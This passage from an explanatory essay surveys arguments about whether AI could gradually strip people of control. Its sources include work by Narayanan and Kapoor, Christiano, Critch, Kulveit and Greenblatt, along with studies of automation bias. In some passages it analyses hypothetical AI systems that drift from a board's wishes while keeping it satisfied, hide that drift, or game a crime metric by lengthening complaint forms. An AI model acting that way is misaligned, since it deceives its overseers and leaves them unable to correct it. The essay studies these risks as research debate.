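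Open models, which anyone can download and run, could make exclusive access less likely. Journalists and opposition parties could get good advice from them and use them to check information from the government's AI. But the best open models are some months behind the strongest closed ones, and downloading a model doesn't provide the computing power to run many copies of it. Someone who can run a million copies has a large advantage over someone who can run a hundred copies of the same model. How much the delay matters depends on the speed of progress. Hadshar accepts that power could stay widely spread if AI contributes only modestly to AI research, because competitors would then have time to catch up.

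*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that concentration of power doesn't by itself prove that people will be permanently disempowered, and that anyone who predicts this must explain why attempts to correct it would fail. Forethought has a fairly clear explanation for a country with a fully automated army, where the people who would have resisted no longer have any force behind them. Its explanation is less complete for slow concentration, because courts, voters, competitors and rival politicians would have years to act, and most would have a strong interest in doing so.

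## The case that ordinary institutions will keep control

Courts, voters and competitors may well respond to a shift in power if they have years to do so. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take this view of AI in general in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They think it may change nearly everything, but that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs.

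### Decades to adapt

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and making the changes people need to use those products well. Invention can be quick, but the other two steps are slow. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because they first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers.

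The risk of serious mistakes also slows adoption. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after only a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by learning from their own driving, but this took more than two decades because companies had to expand their tests cautiously.

The popularity of chatbots can hide how slowly AI is spreading. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan noted that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in September 2025, adds that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after their release. If AI spreads this slowly, a town might lose its employers over a generation instead of within a few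 years, and voters could try several remedies in that time.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to remain useful. As AI takes over more tasks, they think a growing share of human work will be telling AI what to do and overseeing it. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?* questions the comparison of AI with earlier machines. When engines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that used their brains, but it is unclear what work they would do once machines replaced brain power too.

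### Control without approving every decision

Narayanan and Kapoor think that having a person approve each of an AI's decisions seldom works, because the person becomes a rubber stamp or the organisation loses out to a less careful rival. Kulveit and colleagues fear the same competitive pressure and conclude that people will lose influence, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to use better kinds of control, such as audits, monitoring and circuit breakers. They also borrow two ideas from computing. "Least privilege" means giving a system access only to what it needs for its task, and reversible design means that people can undo what it does.

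The benefits agency could combine several of these. It could let its AI system decide claims but require an official's consent before the system stopped more than 1% of payments in a day, and it could wait a day before any decision took effect. The update with the blank column would have hit the 1% limit almost immediately, and claimants would have kept their money while staff looked for the mistake. Nobody would have had to check all 10,000 decisions. According to the guide, controlling AI without first aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

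Organisations would have reason to adopt such controls because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. In the self-driving industry, Waymo had the best safety record and became the market leader, while Cruise fell behind after regulators revoked its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that markets often need regulators' help. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies all neglected safety until regulation made them bear the cost.

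They also discuss social media, where this hasn't worked. Everybody knows whose car it was when a self-driving car hits someone, but researchers can't agree on whether a social media feed has made a country angrier, so neither customers nor regulators put much pressure on the company. A gradual loss of influence is more like the social media case, because citizens can't identify the automated decision that took it away.

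These controls also protect the operator from the machine but do little to stop the operator from using it against other people. A 1% limit wouldn't stop ministers from making the rules slightly stricter every year, and a minister who wanted to cut off a hostile region could simply give consent. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise part of this problem, writing that a very powerful company might take civilisation down with it before the market punished its carelessness, and that such concentration of power is a bigger problem than AI accidents. They leave out military AI, so their optimism doesn't extend to flash wars or robot armies.

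### Resilience, if someone pays for it

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they compared it with attempts to keep powerful models out of circulation. Restricting access creates a single barrier, which could fail as soon as someone finds a cheaper way to train such models, whereas resilience spreads many defences across society. The internet, for example, became safer because companies paid people to report security flaws, tested software automatically and patched it faster, not because governments restricted access to computers.

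The essay is mainly about criminals and hostile states, but resilience also helps with accidents. A hospital that can work on paper for a week can survive either a cyberattack or a faulty software update.

Resilience requires legislators, agencies, schools and hospitals to work together. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at organising this, and call its record on resilience "underwhelming". This weakens any prediction that ordinary institutions will cope, because they haven't yet done the work that the prediction depends on.

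Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that American security agencies and eight large technology companies are urging a rapid switch to new forms of encryption after recent advances in cryptography. The switch will test how quickly ordinary institutions can adapt. The warning came quickly, but small hospitals and town councils still have to replace their systems.

### Which assumptions 2026 has strained

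Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its abilities improve rapidly, so they say technical breakthroughs shouldn't change anyone's opinion of their view. But some of the progress in 2026 makes their narrower claims harder to defend. They wrote that AI would far surpass people, as it has at chess, in relatively few real-world mental tasks. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that in November Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

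This isn't a clear refutation, because a person worked with the AI and because a computer can check a proof without running experiments in the outside world, which makes mathematics more like chess than like running a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor made firmer predictions about two other tasks. They expect trained people to match AI at forecasting political events and at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are wrong about persuasion, that will matter more for human control than any theorem, because voters and officials would be easier to manipulate.

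AI's role in AI research is a more serious problem for their view. In September 2025 they thought the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now say they take the possibility seriously and will test for it regularly. In their first tests, AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers firmly rejected. But Anthropic estimated that by August, Claude was already leading about a quarter of the company's research and development.

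Many of the obstacles that slow AI adoption lie outside AI companies, in customers' habits, hospital rules and regulators' caution. These obstacles matter much less when a company uses the AI system it builds. AI companies could therefore become dependent on AI within a few years, even if most other organisations take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a better design can't remove the obstacles outside the company. However, they concede in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

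Kapoor and colleagues also changed their tone in November 2026, when they described institutions as a source of stability but said that they need "serious reforms" to keep serving their purpose. Continued human control therefore depends partly on reforms that nobody has carried out yet. Gradual change may also produce new kinds of outcomes. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that slow effects don't by themselves make AI continuous with past technologies.

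### Societies that fight back

People may also resist when their institutions fail them. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes this argument in *Why do we need social singularity?*, which criticises the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues. He finds that the feedback loops in these scenarios only make matters worse. The scenarios give little attention to feedback that could counteract the harm, such as a cook who loses her job to automation joining a party that wants to tax automated companies. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi (2026), similarly criticises writers who imagine AI simply dissolving human institutions.

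Jedlička stresses that people react to what they believe is happening. If voters blame AI for a wave of redundancies, politicians may restrict it even if bad management was the real cause. People alarmed by a prediction that they will lose control could even act in time to prevent it. He calls it a "social singularity" when people's expectations of powerful AI change society so much that the technology's development changes direction before powerful AI arrives.

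This argument is strongest against the claim that disempowerment would be global. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls AI development. Disempowerment that advances in one of these places might stall in another. Many of the workers now under threat are also skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the workers earlier machines replaced.

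Much of the historical evidence shows only that the process would be less smooth. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, failed to stop mechanisation. Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had little lasting effect. He also expects people whose income depends on AI to defend it, and warns that a government could strengthen its position by crushing a revolt. Kulveit and colleagues consider a revolution but assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. Jedlička finds their treatment too brief, but he doesn't explain how the rebels would win.

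The difference between a disturbance and a halt depends on how strong resistance is while people still have power. People who have lost nothing have little reason to resist, and people who have lost everything have no means to. Suppose competition pushes people out with a constant force of 1. If L is the share of their influence that they have lost, their resistance might be

k × L × (1 − L)

where k measures how well they organise. Resistance peaks when they have lost half their influence, at k/4. If k is 3, the peak is 0.75, so the decline slows to a quarter of its original speed at the halfway point and then speeds up again. If k is 5, resistance matches the pressure once people have lost about 28% of their influence, and the decline stops there. A sudden shock that cost them more than about 72% would still be irreversible, because they would have too little power left to recover. In this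 model, resistance can stop a steady decline only if k is at least 4. Jedlička's examples make it very likely that k is above zero, but they don't show that it is as high as 4.

### Did people ever have control?

Some sceptics think people have little control to lose. Chin and colleagues cite Lee (2021) for the argument that people never had control. Nobody planned the industrial revolution. Even today, a majority of citizens in a democracy couldn't reliably force a company to shut down a data centre, because the law protects the owner.

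The best reply is that control comes in degrees. Chin and colleagues always ask who is in control, and at what level. Citizens may be unable to close a particular data centre tomorrow, but they can elect a parliament that changes the law on data centres. In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which is now recovering. Nobody was in charge of humanity, but people were able to notice a dangerous mistake and correct it, and that ability is valuable and can be lost.

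The objection is still a useful warning against overestimating how much control people had before AI. Owners who ignore the public after automating a factory may have ignored it before. To blame AI, one would have to show that people used to have some influence over the owners, for example through strikes, and that automation removed it.

### Delegation that people would choose again

People may also be better off with less control. In a 2022 paper that Chin and colleagues summarise, Nyholm argues that controlling oneself is usually good but controlling other people can amount to slavery, so some forms of control over AI may be wrong too. Vacek replied in 2023 that people should have limited but considerable control over AI.

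Delegation can be a form of self-control. In 1997 the British government gave the Bank of England the power to set interest rates, partly because politicians are tempted to cut them before elections. Ministers gave up day-to-day decisions to get stable prices, which they wanted more. If people who had thought carefully about letting AI make a decision would still approve of it, it seems odd to call that a loss of control.

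Matthew Barnett compared humanity's possible decline with that of the aristocracy, and he would accept a loss of influence if it happened peacefully and lawfully. He points out that retired people can live well without working because the law protects their savings. His argument allows for AI with its own aims, but it could also apply to obedient AI.

The Bank of England example also suggests the best reply, because voters can see what happens to prices and Parliament can take back the Bank's power. People remain in control of an arrangement with AI if they understand what they have delegated and can end it when they change their minds. Their approval is much weaker evidence of control if AI has shaped their opinions. Most workers expect to retire and want the law to protect pensions, which gives retired people a protection that a whole society without work would lack. An irreversible handover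 might still be good for people, but they would have given up control.

### From discontent to resistance

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll AP-NORC published in October 2026, found that 64% of US adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% think development is too slow. But answering a poll requires no sacrifice, so the result doesn't show whether people would change their vote because of AI or pay more for a service that used less of it.

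The workers who build AI have more power than the general public because their employers still need many of them. In 2023, OpenAI's staff got their chief executive reinstated by threatening to resign. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but signing a letter is much easier than threatening to resign.

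Some states have gone further and passed laws. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of such a company's revenue. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

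Congress has moved more slowly. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major federal proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. The idea has some industry support. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has published a five-part plan for legislation.

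Resistance works when it stops organisations from doing something they would otherwise have done, and their rivals can't do it instead. Britain's factory laws of 1802 and 1819 changed little because hardly anyone enforced them. The 1833 law appointed inspectors to enforce it. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. The contract covered all the major studios, so none could gain an advantage by refusing its terms. But the writers won partly because the studios still needed them.

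By this standard, the American state laws are a modest start. They make companies disclose more, but disclosure alone doesn't force a company to withhold a model from release. The federal proposals would have more force, but they mainly concern dangerous models. A power to block those models wouldn't make a benefits agency keep its caseworkers or give citizens more influence over an automated ministry.

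The proposed measures may also come late. Most of those in the SAFE AI Act, one of the three proposals, would take 18 months to start. By comparison, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it in six months.

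## Would AI that serves its users keep people in control?

Voters and legislators might act sooner if they had better advice. If every citizen, official and company director had a highly capable AI system that was loyal to them, they would be hard to trick or outmanoeuvre. A cook whose restaurant was about to close could ask her system why her town was losing employers and what she could do about it. The system could also invest her savings and negotiate her rent as skilfully as any company's AI. If people with this kind of help still permanently lost control, the obvious suspicion would be that some of the AI had not been loyal. On this view, intent alignment is enough to keep people in control, and losing control of obedient AI is not really a separate risk from misalignment.

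### Copying whatever works

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) states this idea most carefully. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one to gain about as much "flexible" influence. Flexible influence is influence that people can decide how to use later, like money in the bank.

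Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%, split among 99 groups that each have as much as the AI. If every group can copy whatever the AI does, all 100 parties should do equally well on average, so humans keep 99% of the influence. For example, when the unaligned AI makes a profitable trade, a group's own AI can make similar trades and give the profits to the group.

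Christiano was writing about competition with unaligned AI, but his argument also applies when there is no unaligned AI. A careful company could automate as fast as a reckless one, as long as its owners could still decide what to do with the profits.

Christiano thinks the assumption is close enough to true to be useful, though not strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people may not know how to build aligned AI, but other problems would remain even if they did. A group with 1% of the world's power might threaten to destroy everything unless it got half, and the other 99% would gain nothing by copying the threat. Simple ideologies may be easier to spread than subtle values. Effective institutions may also be easier to build around short-term targets than around what people care about. Christiano thinks institutions are still weaker than the people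 in them, but he says this problem would worry him more if AI alignment weren't an issue.

People also want things other than influence. If an AI with 1% of resources invests everything in the future and humans invest only a tenth of their 99%, the AI makes about 9% of the total investment (1 / (1 + 9.9)). Christiano considers this a one-time loss, which the majority could partly reverse by taxing savers.

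Even if the assumption holds, people only keep the shares they start with. A worker whose influence comes entirely from being needed has little for a loyal AI to invest. The assumption could also hold in a world ruled by a few people, if they owned most things to begin with.

### Companies that run without their owners

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch described how people might lose control with no single culprit. In his story, new software lets managers automate most of their own work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade more and more with one another, in materials, construction and robotics, until they form a "production web" that needs nobody outside it. Their employees leave with generous retirement packages. Goods become so cheap that it is hard to prove in court that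 anyone has been harmed. Board members can't tell whether the companies still serve people or merely appease them. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them, and production gradually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need.

Critch tells the story several times with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In another, banks keep up with the automated companies, but strict countries lose business to lax ones. He calls such a pattern a "robust agent-agnostic process" and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, where it hardly matters who leads and anyone who wanders off soon catches up. Fixing one company's AI wouldn't stop the process, because another company would take its place.

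Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied that the AI in this story sounds misaligned. Christiano argued that a company that served its shareholders would automate just as quickly and trade with the same partners, but would still use its wealth as they wished. If food ran short, the company would work as hard to get them food as it had to build factories. The story also describes the companies' true objectives as opaque networks of parameters left over from training, so it is a poor example of obedient AI. Kosoy added that even if loyal AI systems were bad at cooperating, their owners could ask them to design better ones.

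Critch responded with the example of a company that has a board of directors and an AI chief executive. At first they meet regularly so that the board can correct the AI's decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without meeting. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board insists. Boards at other companies do the same, and each wishes the others would stop, but none manages to arrange it.

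Christiano thought this AI was misaligned too, because it keeps the board satisfied from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants. The story leaves out whether the AI would change course as soon as the board asked, which would settle the matter. If it would, it is obedient, and the board is failing to use its power. If it would refuse, or hide how far things had drifted, its goals conflict with the board's. Critch's story describes a risk separate from misalignment only if the AI is obedient, but then he has to explain why nobody can stop the companies. In one version, the reason is that governments would have to fight the people who depend on the companies to survive, which makes the production web a case of over-reliance.

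They also disagreed about how quickly people with other priorities would fall behind. Suppose everyone else reinvests 99% of their income and you reinvest 95%, spending the rest on a good life. If wealth grows in proportion to the reinvestment rate, then by the time the economy is 10,000 times larger, your share of it has fallen to

10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

of what it was. Christiano's own rough estimate was a fall of about half, but his conclusion holds either way, since you would still have an enormous fortune.

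The disadvantage Critch had in mind was the time it takes to consult people. A company that waits a week for its board to approve a deal may lose it to a rival that decides in a second. Christiano's answer is that owners don't need to approve deals, only to decide what the profits are for, which would take very little time. But a board that hasn't followed the business in ten years may not know what to ask for, or whether it got it.

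### A cost paid once or every week

The same argument came up again in 2025, in the comments on the gradual disempowerment paper. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubted that humanity would lose its power if researchers could make AI loyal to individual people at little extra cost. He argued that directors, shareholders and politicians would ask their AI how a proposed change would affect their own power, and would reject one that left them with none. They would do this out of self-interest, without needing to cooperate with anyone.

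Another participant replied by imagining a contest between two teams. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same but insists that its human members stay in charge. Team A has fewer constraints, so it should win, and its humans will no longer be in charge. Greenblatt answered that Team B's AI could make all the same moves. It would only have to keep its humans alive and eventually let them decide how to use what it had won.

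Losing 1% of its strength once to stay in charge would hardly matter to Team B. If it lost 1% every week, it would have 0.99^52, or about 59%, of Team A's strength after a year, and about half a percent after ten years. Greenblatt expects something close to a one-time loss, while in Critch's example the loss recurs every time the board meets. Neither has measured the loss, but companies that already use AI heavily could begin to do so by comparing how fast similar projects move with and without human approval.

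### AI that belongs to somebody else

Kulveit replied with his paper's point that most AI serves institutions, not individuals. He imagined a citizen who asks a helpful AI about gradual disempowerment. It politely confirms that the danger is real and that the government needs massive reform. It then explains that it can't advise on anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and its overseers are watching, and offers mental health advice instead. This AI does what its operator wants but is little use to the citizen.

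Greenblatt replied that organisations ultimately belong to people, since shareholders own companies and voters choose governments. He thinks both groups would be too shrewd to let an AI put an organisation's mission above their own interests.

This argument is more convincing for a founder with a controlling stake than for someone with a small pension. A commenter on Critch's post pointed out that companies try to raise the value of their shares, which is different from benefiting the people who own those shares. A nurse's pension fund might own part of the hospital chain that replaces her. The chain's AI could eliminate her job to serve its shareholders, in the usual sense, and this would raise the value of her pension a little. Her own AI could tell her exactly what was happening, but she would have far too few votes to stop it.

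### Loyal to which of your wishes?

A person with a perfectly loyal AI may still want incompatible things, such as to hear the truth and to be left in peace. Kulveit calls this "self-unalignment". An AI could help its user think the conflict through, but he suspects the result would depend heavily on how it did so, and could be very bad. He doesn't trust the argument that later AI systems will solve this, though he admits today's systems sometimes handle such conflicts surprisingly sensibly.

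Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, suggested a "law of conservation of wisdom" in the same discussion. If people lack wisdom, an AI that satisfies their preferences won't supply it. Hugo Chávez could have asked the world's best economists about price controls, and they would have told him the controls would be bad for Venezuela. He didn't ask, didn't listen, or had other priorities, and Byrnes sees no reason why an AI adviser would have changed that. He also mentions the American officials who obstructed COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic. Nobody needed a brilliant adviser to see that this was a mistake, but junior staff were probably asking what the standard procedure was, and their superiors were probably asking how to avoid embarrassment. A loyal AI could have answered both questions well without improving the policy.

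Developers could build AI that makes people wiser by giving more weight to the wishes those people would endorse after careful thought. But this AI would be designed to change its users' minds, so they would no longer fully control it. Byrnes argued both sides and didn't reach a conclusion.

Wei Dai had raised a similar problem in the comments on Christiano's essay, arguing that a loyal AI that goes along with its user's mistakes will do worse than one that pursues its goals without such limits. Christiano replied that he had in mind a broader instruction than "start a car company", something like "make money and ensure that I stay in control of the company and its profits". An AI with this instruction could refuse a foolish merger without deciding what its user should value. The instruction would work for people who wanted to stay in control and knew to say so.

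People have always ignored good advice, and they have usually been able to recover and try something else. To explain a permanent loss of control, Byrnes's argument from foolishness therefore also needs mistakes that people can't undo, or AI that lets them keep making the same mistake for much longer than they otherwise could.

### When a number replaces the goal

The scenario in the first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is the hardest to classify. Christiano argues that machine learning will make people better at getting what they can measure, which could cause "a slow-rolling catastrophe" as everything harder to measure loses out.

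Suppose a police force tells its AI to reduce reported crime. At first the AI sends patrols to the right streets, but later it finds that a longer complaint form reduces the number of reports more cheaply. In a comment on Sam Clarke's *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020), Donald Hobson pointed out that no sharp line separates education programmes or cleaning up lead pollution from rewiring people's brains. Reported crime could fall at every step from one to the other.

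Whether this AI is misaligned depends on what it and the police chief each know and want. If it knows that the chief wants less crime and lengthens the form anyway, its aims conflict with the chief's. If it explains what the form is doing and the chief keeps it because good figures earn a bonus, the AI is obedient and the chief is at fault. Or both may be unable to tell whether crime has fallen, because complaints are the only evidence, in which case the AI may be trying to help and failing.

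The same question applies to the production web and to the video service that fills its schedule with whatever people watch longest. Critch's companies use software trained to produce good business results, and it is unclear whether it would drop that target if the owners asked. If "misaligned" covers every AI that pursues a target people would reject after careful thought, all three scenarios belong to ordinary alignment research. The only separate risk is then that people understand the result and still choose it, or can't agree on how to avoid it. If an AI has to disobey an explicit instruction to count as misaligned, nearly all of gradual disempowerment remains a separate risk. The test used here is what the operator intends, so a police AI that ignores the chief's real wish is misaligned, but one that produces good figures for a chief who prefers them is not.

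People can agree on every event in a story and still disagree about whether it is evidence of a separate risk. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better training might fix an AI that mistakes complaints for crime, but it wouldn't change the incentive created by the chief's bonus.

*Critiquing “What failure looks like”* doubts that the scenario is likely enough to worry about. In its summary, the argument for the scenario depends on machine learning favouring easily measured goals much more strongly than people and institutions already do. Schools, for example, taught to the test long before AI. The problem is arguably easier now in one respect, since a police chief can ask a language model for less crime, but developers still train many systems on results they can score automatically.

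### Ten companies and one stock of fish

Suppose ten companies share a stock of 100,000 tonnes of fish, which grows by 10,000 tonnes a year. Each company has a capable, honest AI system that is loyal only to that company. Each company catches 1,500 tonnes a year, so the stock shrinks by 5,000 tonnes a year and runs out after 20 years. A real stock would probably collapse sooner, because fish stocks recover more slowly as they shrink. If each company caught 1,000 tonnes a year, the stock would last indefinitely.

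The table shows what a company's future catch is worth to it today, in tonnes. A patient owner discounts future fish by 3% a year, and an owner with expensive debts by 8%.

| What happens | Company's annual catch | Value at 3% | Value at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cuts back | 1,500 for 20 years | 22,300 | 14,700 |
| It cuts back alone | 1,000 for 22 years | 16,100 | 10,200 |
| All ten cut back | 1,000 indefinitely | 33,300 | 12,500 |
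| It cuts back with eight others | 1,000 for 200 years | 33,200 | 12,500 |
| The other nine cut back and it doesn't | 1,500 for 200 years | 49,900 | 18,700 |

If all the owners are patient, each AI will advise against cutting back alone, because the other companies would catch most of the fish. But it can also propose a binding agreement that takes effect only when all ten companies have signed. Cameras would record every catch, and each company would pay a deposit that it loses if it cheats. Signing would then be worth 33,300 tonnes to each company, compared with only 22,300 for refusing. The AI systems could draft this agreement in an afternoon, and each owner could trust their own AI's explanation of it. Christiano and Kosoy would predict this outcome.

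The agreement would also work with only nine of the ten companies. If one company refuses, the others would do better to drop the condition and sign anyway, and the company that refused would be better off than any of them. A loyal AI might therefore truthfully advise its company to wait. All ten AI systems can reach the same conclusion, and if every company waits for the others, the stock keeps shrinking.

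An indebted owner gains more from emptying the sea than from preserving it, so a loyal AI would recommend against signing. If only one company is in debt, the others could pay it the equivalent of 2,200 tonnes to make up the difference, since each of them gains 11,000. But the indebted company's AI would advise it to ask for more, and patient companies might pretend to be in debt. If all ten owners discount the future by more than about 5.6% a year, their AI systems will all recommend fishing until nothing is left. The owners will then knowingly wipe out the fish, even if everyone else in the town wants to keep them.

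AI advice can't make anyone sign an agreement. A government can impose quotas instead, but it has to choose sensible ones. Canada set quotas for northern cod off Newfoundland and still had to close the fishery in 1992, after the stock collapsed. Officials had relied on overly optimistic estimates of the stock, so honest AI might have helped.

The example disproves the strict claim that a lasting loss always means some AI was misaligned. Ten patient owners could lose something they all wanted to keep even though each had perfect control of their own AI. The example doesn't show that AI would make such losses more common, since fishing fleets have depleted fish stocks without AI.

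### What each side has to assume

Loyal AI will keep people in control only if it is good at politics and bargaining as well as business. One participant in the discussion of Critch's post described a scenario in which well-meaning AI systems that are bad at military bargaining persuade their governments to make automatic threats, which are then carried out, causing a war. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that leaders were unlikely to hand such decisions over completely to systems that incompetent, and that an AI powerful enough to be given this authority should be able to forecast the danger. His reply is plausible for AI that is better than people at everything, but less certain for AI that is excellent at writing software and mediocre at diplomacy, because its successes might lead people to trust it in areas where it is weak.

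People also have to ask for advice and act on it while they still have the power to do so. They need AI that answers to them personally, and enough wealth, votes or legal rights for it to use on their behalf. They also need to be able to make and enforce agreements.

Critch and Kulveit's arguments hold only if keeping people involved is a recurring disadvantage, large enough to matter before anyone responds. Bargaining must also fail, even among those with the power to stop the process. Like Davidson, Shulman finds such a failure hard to believe, because a few leaders could stop the process and loyal advisers would warn them that their own lives were at stake. He expects the outcome to resemble the avoidance of nuclear war more than the slow progress on climate change. His argument gives strong reason to doubt extinction, but much weaker reason to doubt a future in which those leaders are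 safe and most other people have lost their influence.

A researcher who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper said the question for him was whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. He compared people to monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of the monkeys have honest human representatives, but the city keeps growing, and companies and the government keep bidding for the land. Even monkeys with index funds eventually have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent. In this analogy, though, the humans who run the city don't work for the monkeys. If monkeys owned the companies and elected the government, their representatives would be on both sides of every sale, and it would be much harder to explain how the monkeys lost the forest.

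## Do people catch AI errors and keep the skill to take over?

Even an AI adviser with no misaligned goals makes mistakes, so it helps people stay in control only if they can tell its good advice from bad. According to the over-reliance argument, people will get worse at this as AI improves and will eventually be unable to do the work themselves. Researchers have good evidence that people miss AI errors. Their evidence that experts lose skills is mixed, and hardly anyone has studied whether a whole organisation could take over from its AI.

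### Missing a wrong answer

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch the gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some of the students had a computer that usually alerted them to problems. They noticed only 59% of the problems it missed, while students without the computer noticed 97%. In a simulator study that Mosier and colleagues published in 1998, nearly all the professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong.

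*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 2,784 people in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that supposedly came from AI, and judged whether the figure was right. The researchers wrote the figures themselves so that they could control the errors. Participants judged about two-thirds of the last seven figures correctly. Four of those seven were wrong, so someone who rejected every figure without looking at the tables would have scored 57%.

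People caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. This is worrying because better AI will probably make fewer typing mistakes, so a larger share of its remaining errors may be the kind people miss.

People who distrusted AI caught more errors than people who liked it. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. Half the participants had to enter the right number whenever they rejected a figure, and this extra work led them to reject fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. Nobody in the experiment read the tables without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the mistakes the suggestions caused.

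*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) did include people who worked alone. Its three experiments, with 1,372 participants, used questions whose obvious answer is wrong. In a well-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven questions, and two-thirds of them could consult a version of ChatGPT secretly set up to give the wrong answer on randomly chosen questions.

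In a study by Shaw and Nave, people consulted ChatGPT on about half of the questions. When they did, they followed its advice 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. People without AI answered 46% of the questions correctly. People with AI scored 71% on the questions where it was right and 32% where it was wrong. They were also more confident in their answers than those without AI.

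Following the AI may still have been a sensible habit. If people behave the same way however often the AI is wrong, access to it raises their scores as long as it is right more than about 36% of the time ((45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5)). ChatGPT is normally right about such questions far more often than that. So the experiment shows that people seldom check the AI's answers, but not that they would do better without it.

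People rejected more wrong AI advice when they were offered a bonus and got feedback. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, half of the 450 people in the third experiment received a 20-cent bonus and found out immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% for the others. Beck and colleagues' bonus had no such effect, so the feedback may have mattered more than the money. Many people who review AI decisions get no feedback, such as a caseworker who approves a mistaken refusal and may never hear about the case again.

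Experts also follow wrong advice, though experience helps. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. Less experienced doctors may therefore gain the most from AI while being the least able to notice its mistakes.

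Training in the use of AI doesn't solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 AI-trained doctors diagnosed written cases with ChatGPT's help, and those who saw some wrong recommendations scored about 14 percentage points lower than the rest. Warnings may help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors considered six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually is, and a coloured light that showed how three other AI models rated each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the light can't warn doctors of a mistake that ChatGPT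 and the other three models all make.

### Do experts lose their skills?

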